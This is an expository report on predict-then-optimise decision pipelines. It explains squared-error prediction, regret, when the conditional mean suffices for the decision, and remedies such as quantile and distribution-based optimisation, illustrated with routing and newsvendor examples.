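# Predict-then-optimise pipelines: from squared prediction error to the cost of a decision

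## The pipeline and its parts

A predict-then-optimise pipeline is a two-step method for making decisions that depend on a quantity not yet known. A statistical model first predicts the quantity from the available information. An optimisation solver, software that searches for the best decision the rules allow, then treats the prediction as if it were correct. The predictor comes from machine learning, and the solver from operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with planning and allocating resources.

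A van has to cross a city in the morning, either by motorway or by a bridge road. The motorway always takes 30 minutes. The bridge road takes 20 minutes when it is clear and 60 when it jams, which happens on 10 per cent of dry mornings and 30 per cent of wet ones. The dispatcher does not know these percentages, but she has a log of the weather and bridge time on past mornings. Fitting a model to the log by squared error means choosing the predictions that minimise the sum of the squared differences between predicted and recorded times. With weather as the only input, the model predicts the average recorded time for each type of weather. If the log is long, these averages are about 24 minutes for dry mornings and 32 for wet ones.

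Today it is raining, and the model predicts that the bridge route will take 32 minutes. The solver compares this with 30 minutes for the motorway, so the van takes the motorway and arrives in 30 minutes. The bridge was in fact clear and would have taken 20 minutes.

Real systems follow the same steps on larger road networks. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) describes vehicle routing that may run several times a day. A previously trained model predicts the travel time on every edge of a road network from current traffic, weather, holidays and the time. A solver then finds near-optimal routes for those predicted times.

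### Two formulas and what passes between them

Write $x$ for the covariates, meaning whatever the decision maker observes beforehand (here the weather), and $Y$ for the unknown quantity (the travel times). A predictor $f$ turns covariates into a prediction $f(x)$. The decision is $z$, the feasible set $\mathcal Z$ holds every decision the constraints allow, and $c(z;Y)$ is the cost of decision $z$ when the outcome is $Y$. The log consists of $n$ past pairs $(x_i, y_i)$. The first stage fits the predictor:

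$$\hat f \in \arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \lVert y_i - f(x_i)\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is the model class, the collection of predictors under consideration, for instance all linear functions of the covariates. The second stage computes the plug-in decision, the one that would be optimal if the prediction were exactly right:

$$\hat z(x) \in \arg\min_{z\in\mathcal Z}\ c\big(z;\hat f(x)\big).$$

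The second formula uses only $\hat f(x)$ from the first. In the van example, $\hat f(x)$ predicts a single uncertain number. In a shortest-path test problem that Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) use in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, it is a list of 40 predicted costs, one for each road segment in a five-by-five grid, computed from five covariates. The list doesn't include how far each cost might be from its prediction, or whether two roads tend to jam at the same time. The first formula includes neither the cost function nor the feasible set, so training gives a one-minute error on a road that no sensible route would use the same weight as a one-minute error on the bridge.

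The second formula is often a linear programme, an optimisation problem whose cost is a weighted sum of the decision variables and whose constraints are all linear equations or inequalities. For example, in finding a shortest path, each road segment $j$ has a variable $z_j$ that equals 1 if the route uses the segment and 0 if it does not. The cost is $Y^\top z=\sum_j Y_j z_j$, the total time on the segments used. The constraints require one van to leave the depot, one to reach the destination, and as many to leave each junction in between as arrive there. Letting $z_j$ take fractional values makes this a linear programme. The feasible set becomes a flat-sided solid whose corners are the individual routes. If a linear cost has a minimum over such a set, it reaches it at some corner, so allowing fractional values does not change the minimum.

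Other problems require whole-number answers because, for example, a warehouse is either open or shut. These integer programmes are generally harder to solve, but the pipeline stays the same because it needs only a solver that returns a best decision for any given costs.

### What squared error aims at

The conditional mean, $f^*(x)=\mathbb E[Y\mid X=x]$, is the average of the unknown quantity $Y$ over all occasions with the same covariates $x$. Capital $X$ stands for the covariates before they are observed. On wet mornings, the conditional mean of the bridge time is $0.7\times 20+0.3\times 60=32$ minutes, although the bridge never takes 32 minutes.

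Squared error leads to this number for a simple reason. Fix $x$, let $a$ be any candidate prediction, and split the error in two: $Y-a=(Y-f^*(x))+(f^*(x)-a)$. Squaring and averaging gives

$$\mathbb E\big[(Y-a)^2\mid x\big]=\mathbb E\big[(Y-f^*(x))^2\mid x\big]+\big(f^*(x)-a\big)^2 .$$

The cross term drops out because $Y-f^*(x)$ averages to zero by the definition of the mean. The first term on the right is the variance of $Y$ given $x$, which doesn't depend on $a$. The second is zero exactly when $a=f^*(x)$. When $Y$ is a list of travel times, the squared errors add up across the list, so the argument applies to each entry separately.

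For the bridge on a wet morning, predicting 32 gives an expected squared error of 336. Predicting 20, which is both the most common outcome and the median, gives 480. The difference of 144 is $12^2$, the square of the gap between the two predictions. Minimising absolute error instead would have led to a prediction of 20 and changed the van's route, sending it over the bridge.

The derivation assumes unlimited data and a free choice of predictor. Sadana, Chenreddy and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Contextual Optimization Methods for Decision-Making under Uncertainty* that, under standard conditions, least squares recovers the conditional mean as the data grow. One condition is that the model class contains $f^*$. A straight line fitted to a curved relation converges to the straight line with the smallest expected squared error, however long the log becomes.

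### Decision loss and regret

A prediction has an error, but the dispatcher cares about minutes. Decision loss measures the damage on a single occasion, as the realised cost minus the lowest cost that was possible for that outcome:

$$\ell(z;Y)=c(z;Y)-\min_{z'\in\mathcal Z}c(z';Y).$$

Decision loss is never negative. Elmachtoub and Grigas introduced it for costs that are linear in the unknown quantity, and called it the SPO loss after the initials of their paper's title. On the wet morning above, nobody made a mistake, but the van's decision loss was still 10 minutes because the loss compares its route with the one a dispatcher would have chosen knowing the bridge was clear.

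Regret uses a fairer opponent. Let $z^*(x)$ be the decision with the lowest expected cost given the covariates, $z^*(x)\in\arg\min_{z\in\mathcal Z}\mathbb E[c(z;Y)\mid X=x]$. The regret of a decision rule $\hat z$ is

$$\mathbb E\big[c(\hat z(X);Y)\big]-\mathbb E\big[c(z^*(X);Y)\big].$$

The second term is the full-information cost, which is the cost of the best rule based only on the covariates when every probability is known. Decision loss therefore compares a decision on one occasion with the best choice in hindsight, while regret compares average performance with the best that anyone could achieve from $x$.

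Always taking the motorway on wet mornings loses 10 minutes on 70 per cent of them and nothing on the rest, so the average decision loss is 7 minutes. Its regret is zero, because no rule based only on the weather can average less than 30 minutes on those mornings. Suppose instead that the log contains ten wet mornings, two of them with jams. The bridge's average time in the log is then 28 minutes, so the plug-in decision is the bridge, and the expected journey rises to 32 minutes. Regret is 2 minutes and average decision loss is 9, but the decision loss is zero on any morning when the bridge is clear, so a single day's result is poor evidence of how good a decision rule is.

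Expected decision loss and regret differ by the same amount for every rule, here 7 minutes, so ranking rules by either gives the same order. The difference is the gap between the full-information cost and the perfect-foresight cost, which is the average cost if each outcome were known before deciding.

Such a log is not unusual: with a true jam rate of 30 per cent, ten wet mornings contain two jams or fewer about 38 per cent of the time. Hu and colleagues average regret over both the possible training data and new covariates. For wet mornings and a ten-morning log, that average is roughly 0.77 minutes.

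Terminology varies across the literature. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) uses "regret" for decision loss and "full-information" for the decision one would make knowing the true outcome. Other names for the pipeline include two-stage learning, prediction-focused learning and estimate-then-optimise.

### Why the design is common

Büyüktahtakın (2026), in *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty*, still calls predict-then-optimise the dominant approach in many applications, and notes that it fits well with the older habit in operations research of forecasting first and planning afterwards. Much of its appeal is organisational, because the people who analyse data and those who run operations often work in different departments. Hong, Huang and Li (2026), in *Contextual Decision Making*, point out that adapting a model to each team's objective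 can take a lot of coordination. Their case for sharing models across tasks is mainly about models that generate whole scenarios of the outcome, but they add that predictive methods can also share components.

The first stage can use any regression method, from ordinary least squares to random forests and neural networks, and the second can use any suitable commercial or specialised solver. Neither tool has to be modified to work with the other. Mišić and Perakis (2019), in *Data Analytics in Operations Management*, list the availability of high-quality software for both prediction and optimisation among the things that have helped researchers in the field.

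A person can also inspect the prediction itself. Hu and colleagues think this is crucial for decision support, where a planner may want to judge a forecast and decide how to use it. A dispatcher who sees a predicted travel time of 32 minutes for the bridge can object that the roadworks finished yesterday. She can also reuse the forecast when the constraints change. If the city closes a road, she removes it from the feasible set and runs the solver again on the same predicted times, without retraining. This works as long as the change doesn't affect the unknown quantity. Hong and colleagues give pricing as a case where it may, since a new price changes demand.

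One of the better-documented successes also comes from pricing. Mišić and Perakis describe a system at Rue La La, an online fashion retailer, in which an ensemble of regression trees predicted demand for each item and an integer programme set the prices. Because demand depends on price, the model had to predict demand at each candidate price rather than produce a single forecast. A live pilot raised revenue by about 10 per cent. This is good evidence for combining prediction with optimisation, but it does not show whether training the two together would have done better.

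The main alternative, decision-focused learning, trains the predictor on the cost of the decisions it leads to, but it has practical obstacles. *Scalable Decision Focused Learning via Online Trainable Surrogates* (2025) draws on experience with industrial problems to argue that three issues still prevent its widespread use, including the restrictive assumptions that many methods make about the decision problem. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) stresses the computation needed to call the solver repeatedly during training. Both papers may emphasise the difficulties because they propose remedies, but training the predictor separately does avoid these repeated calls, since it needs no solver until there is a decision to make.

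### Origins

The split is much older than modern machine learning. Klein, in *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies*, traces part of the history to Project SCOOP, which the US Air Force set up in 1947 to compute its own plans. Its chief mathematician, George Dantzig, formulated the linear programming model there and the simplex method for solving it. "Programming" meant drawing up a schedule of actions, not writing computer code.

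The military then funded a group at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh that forecast demand and used the forecasts to set a factory's monthly production, workforce and inventory. The group's scheduling rule had to be simple enough for someone without mathematical training to recalculate in five minutes once a month. Herbert Simon, a member of the group, proved that when the cost is quadratic, a planner can replace uncertain demand with its expected value without making the decision worse, a result known as certainty equivalence. *A Linear Decision Rule for Production and Employment Scheduling* reported findings from this work, which the researchers carried out with a manufacturer's cooperation.

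In finance, *Portfolio Selection* (Markowitz, 1952) divided investing into two steps, forming beliefs about future returns and choosing a portfolio based on them, and dealt only with the second. Sadana and colleagues credit Dimitris Bertsimas and Nathan Kallus with what appears to be the first formal statement of the modern procedure, which uses a trained model and covariates. Bertsimas and Kallus's version predicts a whole distribution.

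### Three sources of loss

Mandi and colleagues observe that perfect predictions would give optimal decisions. Training the prediction model separately from the optimisation step relies on the assumption that better predictions lead to better decisions. Extra cost can still arise in three ways.

The pipeline may predict the wrong summary of the outcome. Suppose that a journey of more than 45 minutes incurs a penalty equivalent to another 100 minutes. On a dry morning the conditional mean for the bridge is 24 minutes, which is under the limit, so the plug-in decision is the bridge. But the bridge jams on one dry morning in ten, which raises its expected cost to $24+10=34$, against 30 for the motorway. The regret is 4 minutes even though the estimate of the mean was perfect, because the cost is no longer linear in the travel time.

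The pipeline may also estimate the right summary badly. The log may be short, as with the ten wet mornings, or the model may be misspecified, meaning that its class does not contain the true relation between covariates and outcome. The records may also be wrong. *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (2026) studies linear programmes whose costs come from a regression model trained on possibly corrupted data.

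Finally, some uncertainty remains however good the predictor is. On wet mornings, a dispatcher who knows the exact jam rates still loses an average of 7 minutes compared with one who could see the day's traffic in advance. A better model of the weather data would not reduce that loss, but a live camera on the bridge would, because it would add a covariate.

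## When the conditional mean is enough for the decision

On the dry morning with the late penalty, the van took the wrong road even though the dispatcher knew the mean exactly, so more data would not have helped her. Even if the first stage always predicts the true conditional mean $f^*(x)$, whether the solver finds the best decision depends on how the unknown quantity enters the optimisation problem.

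### Linear costs

Take a cost that is linear in the unknown quantity, $c(z;Y)=Y^\top z$, and a feasible set that the planner knows in advance. The van's route is of this kind. She picks $z$ before $Y$ appears, so $z$ is a constant as far as the average is concerned:

$$\mathbb E[Y^\top z\mid X=x]=\sum_j z_j\,\mathbb E[Y_j\mid X=x]=f^*(x)^\top z .$$

The left side is the true expected cost of decision $z$, and the right side is the function the solver minimises when its input is $f^*(x)$. The two sides are equal for every $z$, so they have the same minimisers, and the plug-in decision has zero regret. As Liu (2026) puts it in *Decision-Focused Learning: When and Why Traditional Prediction Models Fail*, the conditional distribution enters the problem only through its mean.

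With linear costs, the predictions can leave out the spread of travel times and the correlation between roads without affecting the choice of route. The choice is the same whether a bridge always takes 32 minutes or takes either 20 or 60 with a mean of 32. Correlation has no effect because the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means.

The cost has to be linear in $Y$, but it need not be linear in $z$. The same argument works for any cost of the form

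$$c(z;Y)=a(z)+h(z)^\top Y+g(Y),$$

where $a$ and $h$ can be any functions of the decision and $g$ doesn't involve the decision at all. Replacing $Y$ by its mean changes only the last term, which is the same for every $z$. A fixed charge for opening a warehouse therefore does no harm, and neither does a requirement that the answer be a whole number. The argument does need the decision to leave the distribution of $Y$ alone, which rules out most pricing problems, and it needs the whole decision to be made before $Y$ is known.

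### Quadratic costs and certainty equivalence

A factory manager wants output $z$ to match demand $Y$ and pays a penalty of $(z-Y)^2$. Expanding the square gives $z^2-2zY+Y^2$, which has the form above, with $g(Y)=Y^2$. Producing the mean demand minimises the expected penalty. If the factory cannot make that much, the best output is the feasible one closest to the mean.

Not knowing the demand still increases the manager's average loss. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, a 2026 history of monetary economics, describes the theorem as moving the uncertainty "from the rule to the loss". *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance* (2026) shows that when the best decision is an affine function of the unknown quantity (a linear function plus a constant), the average loss relative to perfect foresight is exactly half the covariance between that decision and the unknown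 quantity. For a penalty of $\tfrac12(z-Y)^2$, this is half the variance of demand.

Simon's certainty-equivalence result covers the harder case of a sequence of decisions. According to *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026), the classical theorem of Simon and Theil requires a linear model, a quadratic loss and additive disturbances.

*Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) explains why certainty equivalence works by reasoning backwards from the last period. Suppose the cost from tomorrow onwards is a quadratic function of tomorrow's state, which is today's state plus the effect of today's action plus a disturbance. When the square is expanded, the disturbance appears only in linear terms, whose expected values depend only on its mean, and in a separate term that no action can change. The best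 action is then an affine function of today's state, so the cost from today onwards is also quadratic, and the same argument applies one period earlier. This version assumes no limits on actions or states. With limits, the future cost can stop being quadratic, and the spread of the disturbances may then affect today's best action. Limits on the decision don't have this effect in a single-period problem.

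Nor is it enough for the loss to be quadratic if the unknown quantity multiplies the decision. Say a planner wants to raise output by 10, and each unit of effort $z$ raises it by $Y$, which has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The expected squared miss is

$$\mathbb E[(10-Yz)^2]=100-20z+1.25z^2 .$$

Plugging in the mean gives $z=10$ and an expected squared miss of 25. The best choice is $z=8$, which lowers the expected squared miss to 20. The plug-in calculation ignores the fact that variance increases with effort. William Brainard made this point about economic policy in 1967. When the effect of an instrument is uncertain and independent of the other disturbances, the optimal response is smaller than the certainty-equivalent one.

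Portfolio choice has the same structure, since uncertain returns multiply the amounts invested. Liu gives mean-variance investing as an example of a nonlinear objective. If an investor uses a single vector of predicted returns in this objective, the variance term is zero for every portfolio, and the solver puts all the money into the asset with the highest predicted return unless individual holdings are limited.

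### When shortage and surplus cost different amounts

A newsvendor decides how many papers to stock before knowing how many people will want one. Each paper short costs $b$ and each paper left over costs $o$, so the cost of ordering $z$ when demand is $Y$ is

$$c(z;Y)=b\,(Y-z)^+ + o\,(z-Y)^+,$$

where $(u)^+$ means $u$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. Given a predicted demand of 10, the solver orders 10, at a calculated cost of zero. It would do so whatever $b$ and $o$ were, because the costs apply only to a mismatch and a single predicted number leaves no room for one.

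To find the best order, let $F$ be the distribution function of demand given the covariates, so that $F(z)$ is the probability that demand is at most $z$. Consider stocking slightly more than $z$. The extra stock goes unsold with probability $F(z)$, costing $o$ per unit, and meets demand with probability $1-F(z)$, saving $b$. The expected cost $C(z)$ therefore changes at the rate

$$C'(z)=o\,F(z)-b\,\big(1-F(z)\big).$$

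This rate never falls as $z$ grows, so the cost is lowest where it equals zero:

$$F(z^*)=\frac{b}{b+o}.$$

The best order is the $b/(b+o)$ quantile of demand. If demand is discrete, this is the smallest order $q$ for which $F(q) \ge b/(b+o)$.

Now let demand be uniform between 0 and 20, with $b=9$ and $o=1$. The expected cost works out as

$$C(z)=\frac{z^2+9\,(20-z)^2}{40}.$$

Ordering the mean, 10, costs 2.5 for unsold papers and 22.5 for missed sales, 25 in all. Ordering the 0.9 quantile, 18, costs $8.1+0.9=9$. A perfect forecast of the mean therefore leads to almost three times the necessary cost. Switching to absolute error would not change the order, since the median is also 10. If the two unit costs were equal, the best order would be the median, which equals the mean here because the distribution is symmetric.

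If demand is normally distributed, the rule is to order the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) gives this rule for several products at once. The multiple is the $b/(b+o)$ quantile of a standard normal distribution, about 1.28 in this example. Two days with the same expected demand can therefore need different orders if demand is harder to predict on one of them.

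### Uncertain limits and later decisions

So far, we have assumed that the feasible set is known and the decision is final. Liu relaxes both assumptions by comparing four problems. Each has a decision $z$ made now and a second decision $v$, called recourse in operations research, made after the unknown quantity $Y$ is observed. In the table, $p$ and $q$ are known costs.

| Where the unknown quantity enters | Uncertain part of the problem | Is the mean enough? | Some of Liu's examples |
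|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the decision made now | $Y^\top z$ | Yes | Routing, allocation |
| Limits, when the later decision has no cost of its own | $p^\top z$, with $Az+Bv\le Y$ | No | Capacity planning, staffing |
| Cost of the later decision | $\min_v Y^\top v$ | No | Dispatch, assignment |
| Limits, when the later decision has a cost | $\min_v q^\top v$, with $Az+Bv\le Y$ | No | Network problems |

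When $Y$ multiplies only the decision made now, the linear argument applies unchanged.

When a constraint depends on an uncertain quantity, a decision that satisfies it at the mean can still violate it in practice. Suppose the dispatcher has to book a van before she knows whether there will be 8 crates or 12, each equally likely. A van with room for 10 fits the mean load but is too small on half of all mornings. Averaging the constraint doesn't determine how to handle those mornings, so she has to decide whether to require room in every case or use a chance constraint, which sets a minimum probability that everything fits.

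Uncertain costs of a later decision cause a different problem, because the mean hides the value of waiting. Give the dispatcher a third option on wet mornings. The van can drive to a junction from which it can see the bridge and still reach either road, at the price of a 3-minute detour. If the bridge is clear the van takes it, and otherwise it takes the motorway. The expected journey is

$$3+0.7\times 20+0.3\times 30=26\ \text{minutes},$$

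against 30 for going straight to the motorway. With the means plugged in, the bridge takes 32 minutes and the motorway 30, so the junction route appears to take $3+30=33$ and the solver rejects it. The regret is 4 minutes. In general, the average of the minimum is no larger than the minimum of the averages, so plugging in the mean makes the option of deciding later look less valuable than it is.

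If the uncertainty is in the limits and the later decision has a cost, the bias goes the other way. The newsvendor problem is an example if sales are treated as the later decision, because stock and demand both limit sales. (Liu's table lists it under capacity-type problems, but it fits the last row better when lost sales carry a cost.) The smallest possible later cost is a convex function of the limits, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at least as large as its value at the average limits. With 10 papers in stock and demand fixed at its mean of 10, the newsvendor misses no sales. With demand uniform between 0 and 20, the newsvendor misses 2.5 sales on average.

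According to *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance*, researchers have bounded the gap between mean-value and fully stochastic solutions since Albert Madansky's work in 1960, mostly with inequalities of this type.

Linear programming duality turns a minimisation with $Y$ in its constraints into a maximisation with $Y$ in its objective, but this does not make the mean enough. In the linear case, a single decision has to serve for all outcomes, so its expected cost depends only on the mean of $Y$. The variables of the dual problem are prices on the constraints, and their best values change with $Y$, just as the van's road changes with the state of the bridge.

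Planning for mean demand works better in large systems. Er and Liu (2025), in *Decision-Focused Bias Correction for Fluid Approximation*, study the common practice of sizing call centres and hospitals as if customers arrived at exactly their average rate. Earlier work justifies this practice by showing that the error disappears as expected demand grows while its variance stays bounded. Er and Liu point out that the error can be substantial when demand is small or highly variable.

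### Products of correlated unknowns

A cost can look linear to the solver and still fail the test, if each coefficient comes from multiplying two predictions. Delivery companies often weight travel time by demand, and different teams may well forecast the two. For unknown quantities $A$ and $B$,

$$\mathbb E[AB\mid x]=\mathbb E[A\mid x]\,\mathbb E[B\mid x]+\operatorname{Cov}(A,B\mid x).$$

Multiplying the two means drops the covariance.

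Suppose a company is choosing between a depot in the city centre and one on the ring road. On clear days it has 10 parcels to deliver, and each takes 10 minutes from the centre. On rainy days it has 30 parcels, and each takes 30 minutes from the centre. From the ring road, a parcel always takes 22 minutes. If half the days are rainy and the models ignore the weather, they predict means of 20 parcels a day and 20 minutes per parcel from the centre. Multiplying the means gives 400 minutes of delivery time a day from the centre, compared with 440 from the ring road, so the company picks the centre. But the true average for the centre is $(100+900)/2=500$ minutes, so the ring road would have been better, even though both predicted means were correct.

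In *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing*, Cameron, Hartford and colleagues (2022) compare the pipeline with end-to-end training, their term for what this report calls decision-focused learning, and give both unlimited data and unrestricted models. For costs that are products of two unknowns, they construct problems in which the ratio of the pipeline's cost to the end-to-end cost grows without bound as the number of unknowns increases. They pair quantities so that at least one of the two is always zero, although both have positive means. The product is always zero, so the option costs nothing, but the pipeline assigns it a positive cost and avoids it. They also prove that for any nonlinear way of combining the two predictions, some distribution and some set of constraints make the pipeline suboptimal.

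According to the same paper, the pipeline is optimal if the coefficients are linear in the predictions, or if they are products of two quantities that are independent given the covariates. One practical way to meet the second condition is to add whatever drives both quantities as a covariate. With a weather forecast, the company in the example could use the centre on clear days and the ring road on rainy ones, for an average of $(100+660)/2=380$. Cameron and colleagues warn that such common causes are numerous and hard to find.

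In one simulation, a facility serving 20 customers is placed at one of 20 candidate sites. A hidden factor such as weather links demand to travel time for half of the sites. When demand and travel time were uncorrelated, the pipeline matched end-to-end training, but it did increasingly worse by comparison as the correlation became more positive. Negative correlation made little difference. The pipeline's estimates were badly wrong there too, but they overstated the cost of the linked sites, which usually left the choice of site unchanged.

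How often this happens in practice is less clear. Cameron and colleagues list published applications in bus planning, ride-sharing and supply chains that multiply demand by a travel time or a cost without controlling for weather or season. They could not obtain the raw data for any of these applications, so the only evidence for a large practical loss is plausible correlations and a synthetic test.

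### Predicting something other than the mean

In several of these examples, the solver would have found the best decision if the model had predicted the cost coefficient itself, which makes the problem linear again. When the coefficient is a product, such as demand times travel time, a company can multiply the two for each past day and fit a squared-error model to the results, so that it predicts the mean of the product. The same method handles the late penalty. If the dispatcher adds the 100-minute penalty to the log whenever the bridge took more than 45 minutes, the model predicts 34 for the bridge on a dry morning, and the solver correctly chooses the motorway.

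The newsvendor needs a quantile of demand. Quantile regression trains the model to estimate the $b/(b+o)$ quantile given the covariates by minimising the average of $b\,(y_i-f(x_i))^+ + o\,(f(x_i)-y_i)^+$ over the log instead of the squared error. This loss is the newsvendor's own cost with the forecast in place of the order. If the spread of demand does not depend on the covariates, the planner can more simply keep the squared-error forecast and add a constant safety stock.

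Changing the target can make a forecast unusable when the constraints change. Suppose several products share a warehouse, and an extra unit of space would save $\lambda$. The best order for each product is then its $(b-\lambda)/(b+o)$ quantile, as long as $\lambda$ is smaller than $b$. A smaller warehouse raises $\lambda$, so a forecast of the old quantile no longer gives the best order.

Sometimes no single forecast leads to the best decision. Er and Liu give an example with two types of customer and three types of resource. One resource serves only the first customer type, another serves only the second, and a flexible one serves both. A unit of the flexible resource costs 6. Each specialised resource is cheaper, but buying one unit of both costs 9. Demand is either 3 units from the first type and none from the second, or the reverse, with equal probability.

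Three flexible units cover both cases and cost 18, while covering both with specialised resources takes three of each and costs 27. But specialised resources are cheaper per unit and can exactly meet any single forecast of the two demands, so a solver given one forecast never buys a flexible unit. If that forecast is the mean, 1.5 of each type, the solver buys 1.5 units of each specialised resource for 13.5 and leaves half the demand unserved. At the example's penalties of 30 and 32 per unit, the expected total cost is 60.

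A plug-in decision is always optimal for some single outcome. Flexibility helps only when more than one outcome is possible, so plugging in a prediction never leads to the flexible choice. The same is true at the dispatcher's junction, where driving directly to the faster road beats making a detour to look first, whatever pair of travel times she enters.

Er and Liu also work out when a suitable forecast exists for every distribution of demand. Each resource that could be worth buying must be the cheapest way to serve at least one type of customer, and must cost no more than the penalty for leaving that customer unserved. The flexible resource in the example fails this test. *Efficient End-to-End Learning for Decision-Making* (2025) reaches a more favourable result, that point forecasts are sufficient for a large class of convex problems if they are trained on the final cost. The two findings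 are compatible because the second concerns single-stage problems, where no later decision can benefit from flexibility.

A network that fails the general test may still have a suitable forecast for the particular demand it faces. Er and Liu tried their method on such a network, with six patient types and seven resources. They based four of the arrival patterns on records from an emergency department in Iowa and made up the other two. After 20 weeks of training data, their corrected forecasts led to costs 62.5 per cent below those from forecasts of the mean. The mean-based plan included almost none of one of the flexible resources. The more telling comparison is with a stronger rival that also allowed for uncertainty, by forecasting arrival rates and then optimising over 500 simulated days. Costs were 31.1 per cent lower with the corrected forecasts than with that rival.

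### Giving the solver a distribution

The more general remedy is to give the solver a set of possible outcomes with weights, so that it can minimise the average cost over them and account for the value of hedging. The outcomes have to represent the spread of $Y$ given the covariates. Bertsimas and Kallus (2014) observe in *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics* that a confidence interval around the predicted mean is no substitute, because it shrinks to nothing as the log grows while demand stays just as variable.

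Their own method uses past outcomes directly and gives more weight to occasions that resemble the present one:

$$\hat z(x)\in\arg\min_{z\in\mathcal Z}\ \sum_{i=1}^n w_i(x)\,c(z;y_i).$$

The weights come from a prediction method. With nearest neighbours, the $k$ past occasions whose covariates are closest to $x$ each get a weight of $1/k$ and all others get zero. Using only exact matches would rarely work, since detailed covariates seldom repeat. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, supplies a more adaptive measure of similarity. Each tree $t$ sorts occasions into groups, called leaves. If $R_t(x)$ is the leaf that $x$ falls into and there are $T$ trees, the weights are

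$$w_i(x)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\mathbb 1[R_t(x_i)=R_t(x)]}{\#\{j:R_t(x_j)=R_t(x)\}} .$$

Each tree divides one unit of weight equally among the past occasions that share a leaf with today, and the formula averages these weights over the trees. An occasion that shares a leaf with today in most trees gets a large weight.

Suppose the ten most similar days had demands of 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 11, 12, 15, 17 and 19. Nearest-neighbour regression would predict their mean, 10. At the earlier unit costs of 9 and 1, ordering 10 would have cost the newsvendor an average of 24 a day over those ten days. The weighted method orders 17, the 0.9 quantile of the ten demands, at an average cost of 9. Both methods use the same neighbours, but the first averages the demands before choosing an order, while the second averages the cost of each possible order and picks the lowest. When the cost is linear in the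 uncertain quantity, the weighted method returns the plug-in decision.

Bertsimas and Kallus prove that, under suitable conditions, the cost of these decisions converges to the full-information cost as the log grows. In their simulated shipment-planning problem, plug-in decisions based on a random forest settled at a higher cost. The weighted problem is about as hard to solve as ordinary sample average approximation (SAA), because only the weights differ. It takes more computation than the plug-in problem because the solver has to handle many outcomes at once.

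Kannan, Bayraksan and Luedtke (2022), in *Data-Driven Sample Average Approximation with Covariate Information*, keep the prediction model and recycle its errors. They fit any regression $\hat f$, record by how much it missed on each past occasion, and add each of those misses, called residuals, to today's prediction:

$$\hat z(x)\in\arg\min_{z\in\mathcal Z}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n c\big(z;\ \hat f(x)+y_i-\hat f(x_i)\big).$$

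If today's predicted demand is 14 and the past residuals ranged from $-8$ to $+9$, the scenarios range from 6 to 23. Kannan and colleagues replace any impossible scenario, such as a negative demand, with the nearest possible value. Every past occasion contributes a scenario, however different its covariates were, so the method needs less data than one that relies on occasions with similar covariates. A flexible model fitted to a short log will have residuals that are too small, because it has partly overfitted the outcomes, so they propose computing each residual from a model fitted without that occasion.

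Sharing residuals across occasions assumes that the distribution of the errors, after adjusting for their size, does not depend on the covariates. The bridge example violates this assumption. On dry mornings the travel time is 4 minutes below its mean nine times in ten and 36 minutes above it otherwise, while on wet mornings it is either 12 minutes below or 28 above. If half the mornings in the log are wet and the dispatcher pools the residuals, her scenarios for a dry morning include travel times of 12 and 52 minutes, which never occur on dry mornings. Her estimated chance of exceeding 45 minutes is also 20 per cent instead of 10. Rescaling the errors would not fix this, because the two distributions differ in shape. Weighting past outcomes by weather would avoid the problem, since it uses only dry mornings to plan for a dry morning.

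Kannan and colleagues prove that if the model is correct, and this assumption and some technical conditions hold, the cost of the decisions approaches the best possible as data accumulate. They also tested the method in simulations with 20 resources and 30 types of customer, including cases where they fitted a straight line to a curved relation. In the main comparison, where the errors had constant size, linear regression with residual scenarios always beat the plain plug-in decision from the same regression. It usually beat nearest-neighbour weighting too, even when the model was wrong. Nearest-neighbour weighting did better in one of the curved cases, when there were only three covariates and at least 80 observations. It also did better in some small samples where the size of the errors varied strongly with the covariates and the residual method did not account for this.

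Although the plain plug-in decision has no guarantee, it often beat the nearest-neighbour methods in these tests, even in large samples, when the errors in demand had a standard deviation of 5. When Kannan and colleagues raised the standard deviation to 20, it performed much worse and lost that advantage.

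## How a prediction error becomes a worse decision

When costs are linear, the solver needs only the conditional mean, but a model fitted to a finite log always estimates that mean with some error. The error makes the decision worse only if it changes which feasible decision has the lowest predicted cost.

Fix one set of covariates $x$. Write $\mu=f^*(x)$ for the true mean costs, $\hat y=\hat f(x)$ for the predicted ones and $e=\hat y-\mu$ for the error. Let $z(y)$ be the decision that the solver returns for a cost vector $y$. Since the cost is linear, averaging over outcomes gives

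$$\mathbb E[\ell(z(\hat y);Y)\mid x]-\mathbb E[\ell(z(\mu);Y)\mid x]=\mu^\top z(\hat y)-\mu^\top z(\mu)=\ell(z(\hat y);\mu).$$

The lowest cost possible in hindsight appears in both expectations and cancels. The regret at $x$ therefore equals the decision loss calculated as if the outcome were its mean. Liu uses this identity to analyse linear problems. When the van takes the bridge on wet mornings because of the short log, the regret is $32-30=2$ minutes, as before. From here on, "true costs" refers to these means, so the decision loss measured against them is regret.

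### One cone for each corner

With two routes, the solver compares two predicted numbers. If we plot each pair of predictions as a point on a plane, the diagonal line where the two are equal separates the pairs that lead to one route from those that lead to the other.

Larger problems divide up in the same way. The feasible set of a linear programme has a finite number of corners $z_{(1)},\dots,z_{(m)}$, and the solver can always return one of them. Group the cost vectors by the corner that is cheapest:

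$$N_j=\{\,y:\ y^\top z_{(j)}\le y^\top z_{(k)}\ \text{for every } k\,\}.$$

Each $N_j$ is a cone, so if it contains $y$, it also contains every positive multiple of $y$. A model that predicts twice the true time for every road therefore picks the best route. The cones are also convex, so if two models lead to the same route, the average of their predictions does too. Together the cones fill the space of cost vectors, and they meet only along boundaries where two or more corners tie. Liu points out that the same is true of integer programmes, which also have a finite set of candidate solutions.

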